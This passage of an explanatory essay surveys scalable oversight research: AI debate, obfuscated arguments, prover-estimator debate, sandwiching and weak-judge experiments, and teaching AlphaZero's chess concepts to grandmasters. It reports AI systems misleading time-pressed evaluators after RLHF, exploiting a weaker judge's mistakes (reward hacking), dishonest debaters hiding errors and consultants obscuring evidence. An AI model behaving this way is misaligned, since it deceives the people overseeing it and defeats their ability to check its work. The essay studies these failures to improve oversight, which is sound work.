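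There is little room for a bigger saving, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. But the 23 bits are useful only to a judge who knows what the gate is supposed to do.

### When the last step needs a new idea

All these methods need a person who can judge the smallest pieces. The person answers the easiest questions alone in amplification, judges the first assistant's work in recursive reward modelling, and decides the final disputed claim in debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares how a debate narrows to an easily checked claim with how a person splits a task into parts they can solve in a manageable time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that most proposals for scalable oversight rely on this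 kind of splitting, explicitly or implicitly.

Splitting a problem into smaller pieces doesn't necessarily make it more familiar to the judge. Suppose the 10th-century reader from the earlier example has to judge a debate about whether an air conditioner will cool a house. After several rounds, the debaters agree about everything except the motor. Alice says an electric current through a coil will turn the shaft, and Bob says it won't. The disagreement is now about a single step, but the reader doesn't know what a current is. Splitting it further would produce claims about magnetic fields, which are no easier to judge.

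People can sometimes check a step in an argument without understanding the words in it. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

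This approach works best in mathematics, where the honest debater can keep breaking an argument down until each step follows a simple rule. The medieval reader could catch Bob in a contradiction, but couldn't work out from logic alone whether coils turn shafts. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely use complex concepts in ways nobody has formalised. They also worry that some arguments may rely on a method of reasoning the judge doesn't know, much as some arguments today rely on probability. A debater would then have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

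The natural reply is that a debater can teach the reader. The rules allow Alice to define a current, explain electricity, or suggest an experiment. If the reader connects a small coil to a battery and the shaft turns, Bob will find the result hard to explain away. If Alice's definitions are misleading, Bob has a reason to point this out. Irving and colleagues compare this to courts, where experts explain technical matters to juries with no background in them.

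Teaching the judge seems a good way to close learnable concept gaps, but it gives up some of the time that debate was supposed to save. A debate that requires a year of physics lessons takes far longer than 20 quick questions. The judge is also in a worse position than an ordinary student, since one of the two teachers may be lying and the judge doesn't yet know enough to tell which. Experiments help if someone can run them soon and safely, but not if the disagreement is about what will happen to a city in 50 years. By definition, teaching can't overcome cognitive closure.

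Debaters could also argue that they can't settle a question, and Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who does so successfully. A missing concept would then lead to no verdict instead of a false one. But a judge who lacks the concept may not realise that they should withhold a verdict.

### Errors that nobody can find

The account with a million entries was easy to debate because the honest debater could work out the true balance at any point, but this kind of check is often impossible. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no solution for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might limit both debate and amplification.

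*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. To defend the claim, Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob must choose a range that does. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give them a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one on an ordinary computer. Bob could soon factor a number like 8,051 (83 × 97), but can only guess the range if the number has 600 digits.

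Whichever range Bob picks, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ones. If Bob guesses at random, the chance that his range still contains a given factor after six rounds is about one in a million. Bob might do better here to explain the primality test to the judge, but rules that require him to locate the error don't allow this, and other arguments may have no such shortcut.

If Bob produced a factor in this example, the judge could divide by it and see that Alice was wrong, so the judge isn't missing a concept. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a time-limited barrier, although the limit is the debaters' computing power, not the judge's time. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the debaters can compute whatever they need.

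Developers could instead make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own computation is short. Developers want to keep the ability to examine part of an argument in detail without rewarding people or systems for hiding errors.

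In prover-estimator debate, a method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice (the prover) still divides a claim into smaller ones. Bob (the estimator) no longer has to find the false one and only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgement settles whether Bob's estimate was right. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only if Alice correctly said in which direction.

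In the example with ten ranges, suppose for simplicity that exactly one range contains a factor. Bob can say so and give each range a 10% chance of containing it. These estimates are consistent, because Alice's overall claim is certainly false even though each part of it is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range Alice picks will probably contain no factor, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice divides that range into ten, Bob can give each part a 1% chance, which shrinks the error again, so Alice gains very little from a flaw in the argument that neither debater can find.

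Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps Alice's average reward for wrong answers low. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is more than a billion for q = 10, so each round can contain only a few claims. Developers also can't use the proof's procedure to build Bob, because it requires the correct answers. They would have to hope that training finds a strategy about as good.

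Honest provers have a harder time under these rules. Suppose the number really is prime, and Bob again gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. His small errors about the ranges add up, making him completely wrong about the number. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be "stable". An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The argument with ten ranges has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each range can add up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion.

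Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much less sensitive to errors. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be badly flawed without changing the majority. ρ is then 4, no matter how many studies there are. A single bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

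The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up. If these conditions fail, the method may reject a true argument, but the limit on what Alice can gain from false ones still holds. The definition of stability took some work to get right, and the July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Prover-estimator debate is a promising way to deal with a shortage of computing power, at least in theory. It doesn't help when the human judge lacks the necessary concepts, because the last round still assumes that the human judgement is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgements among the problems they haven't solved.

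### Is checking easier than producing?

Scalable oversight is much more attractive if judging work is easier than doing it, which Leike and colleagues assume is true for many tasks. They point to problems in NP, such as finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. They also give the less formal example of scientific papers, which reviewers routinely assess with much less work than it took to produce them.

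Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than answering it, because someone who can check whether "yes" is correct can already answer the question. Asking for an explanation as well gives the judge something that may be easier to check.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of amplification and debate, the stronger view that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks this is almost certainly wrong and offers household goods as evidence. Wentworth expects that anyone who thoroughly researched a random object in their home, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually find a defect they hadn't noticed, one that made their life worse and that they would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

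Some of the replies to Wentworth are persuasive. One commenter finds that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features, and adds that a buyer with limited time can reasonably accept a product even if a much longer investigation would show how to improve it. Another reply supports Wentworth, at least for software. People who write their own code can stick to techniques they understand, but people who check someone else's code have to deal with whatever techniques it uses.

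Wentworth also rejects the comparison with NP. No one can write a formal test for which refrigerator best fits their long-term values, so a fast way to check proofs wouldn't help them choose one. A commenter objects that nobody has stated this question precisely enough for it to be a hard computational problem. Both seem to agree that results about NP support easy checking only where someone can specify what counts as success.

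The disagreement arises partly from different comparisons. Assessing a refrigerator is surely easier than designing and building one, as Leike and colleagues would expect, but it could still be too hard for most shoppers to do well. Oversight requires checking to be easy enough that the judge catches the flaws that matter. Manufacturers usually don't try to make defects hard to find, but a system that earns reward from the judge's approval might.

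### Not knowing what to look at

Wentworth argues that people make these bad purchases because they don't know what to pay attention to, which is different from having too little time or lacking a concept. Suppose someone spends a weekend comparing the prices, sizes and energy ratings of 30 refrigerators before buying one. A year later the door seal splits, and they can't replace it because the manufacturer glued it in. They knew what a seal was and could have checked it in a minute, but it never occurred to them to look.

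In the fixed-concepts test, the shopper's mistake could easily pass for a missing concept, because a second weekend spent comparing more energy ratings wouldn't have improved their choice. But if someone pointed to the seal, the shopper would see the problem immediately, which would show that they already had the concept. It makes sense to count this as a time-limited barrier because the shopper lacks assistance, though more hours may be the wrong remedy.

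When a judge could recognise a flaw but has trouble finding it, a critic removes the obstacle by pointing it out. In the holiday debate, for example, the judge knows that people need passports to go abroad but may not think of it until Alice brings it up. The second system in Leike and colleagues' proposal would help someone judging a novel in the same way, by looking for anything missing from the list of things to assess.

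This only partly answers Wentworth, who also thinks people often don't understand what they want. A critic can tell a shopper that a refrigerator is noisy, but the shopper still has to decide how much they care about noise. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, and fears that people won't notice important flaws in the work.

The critic also has to find the flaw, which obfuscated arguments can prevent, and needs a reason to mention it. A salesperson on commission might know about the glued seal and keep quiet. Debate gives the critic a reason to speak by making it an opponent who can win by pointing out the flaw.

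## What oversight experiments have tested

An experiment on scalable oversight needs a judge who would struggle to answer a question alone, and a known answer to compare with the judge's verdict. The judges are usually members of the public or small AI models. Researchers can make the task hard by hiding a text the judge would need, allowing only a few minutes, picking a judge with less skill than the AI system under review, or asking about a field whose concepts the judge never learned. A method that helps a judge who is short of time may not help one who lacks a concept, so the result depends on which difficulty the researchers chose.

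### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues based their 2022 experiment on "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or reliably judge the model's work on their own, and that of experts, who can do both. The non-experts work with the model, using some oversight method, until they are confident in the results. They may not ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. The experts then check how well the non-experts did.

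Cotra's example is medical advice from a language model that has learned from a lot of medical research and a lot of outdated or uninformed writing about medicine. People with no medical training try to make the model give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or the medical literature, and doctors then review the advice. If the non-experts could reliably get only sound advice, and could tell that they had succeeded, their method might also work on tasks for which there are no experts.

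Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. Their non-experts chatted with an unreliable model before answering. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. The other test, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored at most 67% by itself. Published estimates for experts are 90% on MMLU and about 94% on QuALITY without the time limit.

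The reading test imposes a time-limited barrier, since another half hour would have let the participants read the whole story. Many asked the model for quotations, then searched the story to check them. The model saved them reading time, but they still judged the evidence themselves.

Time pressure can also make a model look better than it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training raised the evaluators' approval of the answers more than their correctness.

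The MMLU result is harder to interpret, because a person can benefit from an assistant without judging its answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest. On average they get 40 + 60/4 = 55 right. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each question averages 60. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the others, the average rises to 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, much better than either could do alone, even though the person never caught an error.

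Participants may have been deferring to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU data and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. People may have talked longer about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that they were deferring, but it gives little support to the idea that they succeeded by cross-examining the model. Deferring also becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't.

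### Judges who cannot see the text

Several trials of debate also used QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge, so only the debaters could read it and quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) both used this setup. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

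Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and that more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. Recchia and colleagues explain that stronger consultants led to worse verdicts because judges agreed with them more often, including when the consultants were wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors under consultancy in Michael's trial arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

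These judges had every concept they needed and could have answered by reading the story, so the barrier was a lack of access and help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it.

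### Weaker AI judges

Researchers often use weaker AI models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

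Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps such judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts compared with hearing only the first model. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges mostly stopped checking claims once the critic joined. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic would help little if it can't assess solutions better than the judge can.

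Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare beating it to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side, which is the wrong one half the time. They also think the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who believed everything a mostly honest model said would be very accurate but would provide no oversight.

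Their benchmark measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives to the system's answer when it argues for the true one, and p_F the probability when it argues for the false one. The version of the score they used works out as

2(p_T − p_F),

so it is 2 if the judge always believes the truth and never the falsehood, and 0 if arguing for the truth makes no difference. For instance, p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6 gives 0.4.

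Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics problems with a small AI judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format, consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and a judge that heard no arguments scored 1.24. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from consultancy's poor results. The problems were also easy enough that a judge with time and a calculator would hardly need a debate.

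Engels had AI players compete in several games to study how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. Ability was measured in Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 10 of 11 games. Engels then used the results in a theoretical model of a chain of oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game in which players have to identify a secret enemy, and 10.0% for finding malicious code that another model has hidden in a program.

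Debate looks much better here, but a judge could pick the true answer over the false one half the time by guessing, while few guesses about hidden code would be right. A more encouraging result is that more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. However, the experiment held question difficulty constant, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

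Debate may also be useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it trained without a critic. When a critic was added, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model reached higher accuracy. The paper warns that the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead unless developers constrain it.

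It is hard to tell which barrier a weak AI judge faces. Researchers choose these judges for their lower test scores, and a judge could score low because it lacks the relevant concepts or because it applies familiar ones unreliably. Missing concepts are easier to investigate in human judges, because experimenters can choose people who have never studied a subject.

### Laypeople and specialist questions

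Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of how people without domain expertise use an AI model they know to be right most of the time. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the correct one 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which was still less accurate than always accepting the model's answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. Some participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself, which might not work on a system that lied consistently.

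The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. They answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the AI model. These people were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without a list. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction.

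People who spent 20 minutes checking the model's answer became more confident in it, even when it was wrong. If they had only lacked time, the checking should have made them more doubtful of wrong answers. The result could mean that they lacked the concepts needed to judge the answers, but Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right can find a source that supports one of its claims and take this as support for its conclusion.

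Results from a small comparison group make this explanation more plausible. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. The group is too small to show that AI assistance does harm, but at least some laypeople could evidently find the answers with a search engine.

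This is less surprising because some of the questions required little specialist knowledge. One gave two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Anyone who finds both words in a dictionary can answer it. A question in evidence law might involve a learnable concept gap, where the evaluator lacks a concept but could learn it. Suppose the answer depends on whether a remark is hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone repeats to prove it is true. A layperson who thinks "hearsay" just means gossip would have to learn the legal concept, and perhaps several exceptions, before they could judge the AI's reasoning.

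### Debates about unfamiliar science

Two newer trials tested whether debate helps laypeople judge scientific claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Experts had checked the claims' labels against journal articles. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy was particularly harmful when the consultant defended the false answer to people who had been right, who then kept the true answer in only 49.3% of sessions.

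Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. The study had 507 participants across five experimental conditions. Among those who judged a debate about a particular claim, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

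The improvement after debate was statistically significant but left people only modestly better than chance. They also started below chance, so just making them doubt their first guesses would have produced some improvement. Combining the judges' votes and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. Small AI judges were a poor substitute for people. The accuracy of one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

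After a debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different claim on the same general topic. If the debate had taught them something about the topic, they should have done well on the new claim too. They scored 58.4%, about the same as people asked about the claim they had heard debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the score was not significantly better than chance, so it is weak evidence that anyone had learned a concept.

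Judges probably didn't need to learn a new concept to evaluate many of the claims. One judge, who doubted that supersonic airliners had ever existed, had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported early research. That judge already knew what an aircraft and a market were, but didn't know some of the history. Even someone judging whether mirror life raises safety concerns might rely on a report of what biologists think, without understanding why the mirror image of a molecule behaves differently. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and didn't have domain experts verify them.

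Unfamiliar subjects may also make people rely more on how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories they hadn't read. Techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

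### Which barriers the experiments imposed

The table below compares the main experiments. The hidden-text trials count as time-limited because the judges could have understood the material and only lacked access to it.

| Experiment | Imposed gap | Result | Barrier tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Five minutes for a long story | People rose from 49% to 77% with a model's help | Time-limited |
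| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | No specialist knowledge | People rose from 57% to 75% with a model's help | Missing facts and some learnable concept gaps |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden story | Debate beat consultancy | Time-limited (access) |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker AI judge | No consistent gain over direct answers when nothing was hidden | Skill |
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Little time to evaluate | Training raised approval more than correctness | Time-limited |
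| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Weaker AI judge without a calculator | Debate scored up to 1.42, no arguments 1.24 | Skill and tools |
| Engels | AI overseer 400 Elo points weaker | Estimated 51.7% success for debate | Skill |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | No expertise, about seven minutes a question | People reached 71%, below the model's 75% | Time, missing facts and some learnable concept gaps |
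| Recchia and colleagues, second study | No expertise, about 20 minutes of research | 73% with AI research advice, 74% without | Time, missing facts and some learnable concept gaps |
| Rahman and colleagues | No expertise, strong prior beliefs | Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% | Mostly missing facts and bias |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% | Mostly missing facts, perhaps some learnable concept gaps |
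| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI judge, whole problem visible | A critic helped in three of five combinations | Skill |

Nearly all these gaps are in information, time or skill. Experiments that ask laypeople specialist questions come closest to testing a conceptual barrier, but their overall scores combine questions that need a new concept with questions that need only a fact, so an average of 73% doesn't show how people did on the first kind.

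A better test would start with AI answers that depend on a concept the judges don't have. One group of judges could spend an extra hour examining those answers, while a second group spent the hour learning the concept. If only the second group improved, the barrier would be conceptual. Researchers could then test whether debaters or AI assistants teach the concept as well as a human teacher.

### The need for an answer key

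Even this better test would cover only a learnable concept gap, because someone would have to know the concept to teach it. Scoring has a similar limit, because sandwiching needs experts and its simplified version needs questions that experts have already answered. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes the requirements for a piece of software, and experts assess how closely the document matches what was intended. They could not do this if judging the document took concepts that no human had.

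*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution, using experts who can't identify the right answer to a question but can rule out a wrong one. This could be enough to estimate an AI model's accuracy without anyone knowing the correct answers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model picks a wrong option, there is a one in three chance that the expert has ruled it out. If experts reject 100 of the model's 1,000 answers, it probably got about 300 wrong, so its accuracy is around 70%.

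The experts still have to know enough to reject an option for good reasons. A heart specialist can rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with a patient. But if the right explanation depended on a concept no doctor had, the specialist might reject it because it made no sense to them, and the estimate would then be wrong.

An answer key doesn't have to come from human understanding. Elasky and colleagues could run programs on test cases to see whether they worked. Similarly, a 10th-century experimenter could have asked people to judge the blueprint of an air conditioner, then scored their verdicts by building the machine and measuring the temperature of the room. The experimenter wouldn't have needed to understand the machine any better than the judges did.

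An experiment could test a concept gap that all humans share if a measurement or a computer could determine the correct answer. None of the trials in the table tests such a gap, because people can understand all the problems in them. It would also be difficult to work out why judges failed, because nobody could identify the concept they were missing. And the test would work only where the outcome arrives quickly and without serious harm, unlike the outcome of a plan for a city.

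### From learnable gaps to larger ones

A supporter of these experiments could reply that the experiments don't need to reproduce the largest gap, just as engineers learn about large bridges partly by testing small ones. If the same oversight method helped laypeople judge a legal argument, then graduate-level physics, then current research, each success would be a reason to expect the next. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work the first time, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, so that people can eventually do without the experts' corrections.

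This argument is reasonable, since a method's success should count even if the judges could have learned the subject in law school instead. But the successes so far are modest, and many involve little teaching. Engels also finds that the estimated success rate falls further as the overseen system gets stronger. The rate might level off, but this needs to be tested with larger gaps between the overseer and the system.

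Even a test with a larger gap in law or physics would not show how well an AI system can explain a concept that no person has. The system would have to work out its own explanation, without any record of what confuses people or which examples help. For hearsay, people have written textbooks that a language model can draw on when it explains the concept to a judge. Bowman and colleagues make a related point about their own test, noting that questions like theirs are common on the web and that the model had probably learned from some of them.

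Failures on learnable gaps may be more informative than successes. If a well-designed method can't help a layperson understand a legal concept that students learn every year, it is unlikely to do better with one that nobody has taught. The failures in Recchia's studies don't support that inference, because the methods were simple and participants had only minutes, while lawyers train for years.

Evidence from gaps in knowledge that people can close by learning would be more convincing if the AI system had to teach them a concept from its own work that they couldn't find in a book. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters, comparing the moves the grandmasters chose with those of a stronger machine.

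## Machine concepts that people can be taught

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It never saw a human game, so it may rely on ideas that chess players never had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such ideas to four grandmasters to find out whether people could learn them, as reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains the method in detail.

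They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning something useful, with the irrelevant parts removed, that one player can pass on to help another solve a task. The definition is fairly undemanding because nobody has to be able to put the concept into words.

### Finding concepts without labels

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, called a concept vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a total that is higher when the concept is more strongly present.

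They couldn't label positions by concept, because they were looking for concepts nobody knew. Instead, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best with others that it rated clearly worse. If a concept is the reason for the better plan, its total should be higher along that plan. They therefore required that at every step t

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t),

where v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers at step t of the better continuation, and z⁻(t) is the list at the same step of the worse one. Among the vectors that meet this condition, they looked for the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. (A vector of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version needs the better continuation to win by some margin.)

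Suppose the network used only three numbers per position. The better continuation passes through (2, 0, 5) and (3, 1, 4), and the worse one through (2, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 2). Only the third number is higher in the better continuation at both steps, so the vector (0, 0, 1) separates the two, giving totals of 5 and 4 for the better continuation and 1 and 2 for the worse one. In the real network, one of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 numbers. They also compared the best continuation with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, to reduce the chance that a vector fitted by accident. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

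### Which concepts were new

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching because they represent ideas that every strong player knows or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because a concept that matters in those positions is probably advanced. They then applied two filters.

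One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Each student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. Students learned much faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

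The other filter tested whether the concept was missing from human chess. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the patterns the network produced for grandmasters' games, and then from those it produced for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

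The second filter compares games, though, and people may know a concept that doesn't appear in their games. A grandmaster might understand a slow, risky plan but avoid it because it is hard to carry out with a clock running.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

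| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and led Black to advance a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade, and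 come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The results are encouraging, but the study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If the 13 concepts are the sample, however, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which makes the gain less certain. The grandmasters also had a fixed amount of time and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why those moves failed. More time might have helped, but teaching on this scale probably couldn't keep pace with the training of new systems.

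The method could also miss concepts, because it finds only those that a weighted sum can represent and looks for a single concept behind each plan, when a plan may depend on several. Chess is an unusually easy subject for such a study because players can find out whether a strange move is good by playing on until someone wins.

### A concept or a habit

A grandmaster could have improved by learning a rule of thumb, such as "the answer is probably a quiet move that looks wrong". Many of AlphaZero's solutions go against the usual principles of human chess, so the rule would have worked often. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters in this way, but think that players who routinely look for surprising moves are less susceptible. That is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

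The student networks did have such a comparison. Those trained on examples of a concept did better on new examples than those trained on random positions, which suggests that they learned something specific. But they also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

A better test would include positions where the plan looks right but fails. In the puzzle with the bishop, the queen sacrifice works only because Black's pawn has advanced. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be lost. Someone who had only learned to favor sacrifices would give up the queen in both positions, while someone who understood the idea would notice the pawn. Researchers could also ask the grandmasters to sort new positions by concept. This might be hard even for the researchers, who admit that it isn't clear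 exactly what their two example puzzles have in common.

A useful habit might count as a concept under their own definition, since one player can pass it on to another. But an evaluator needs more than a habit, because someone who has learned only that AlphaZero's odd-looking moves tend to be good will approve the bad ones too.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters faced a conceptual barrier. Schut and colleagues think the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and that AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on the value of the pieces. After seeing one solution, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". That grandmaster sounds like the shopper who overlooks the glued door seal but sees the problem once someone points to it. But the grandmasters knew that the solutions came from a stronger player, so their praise is weak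 evidence that they could have judged the moves themselves. Showing them AlphaZero's move next to a tempting mistake, without saying which was which, would have tested this directly.

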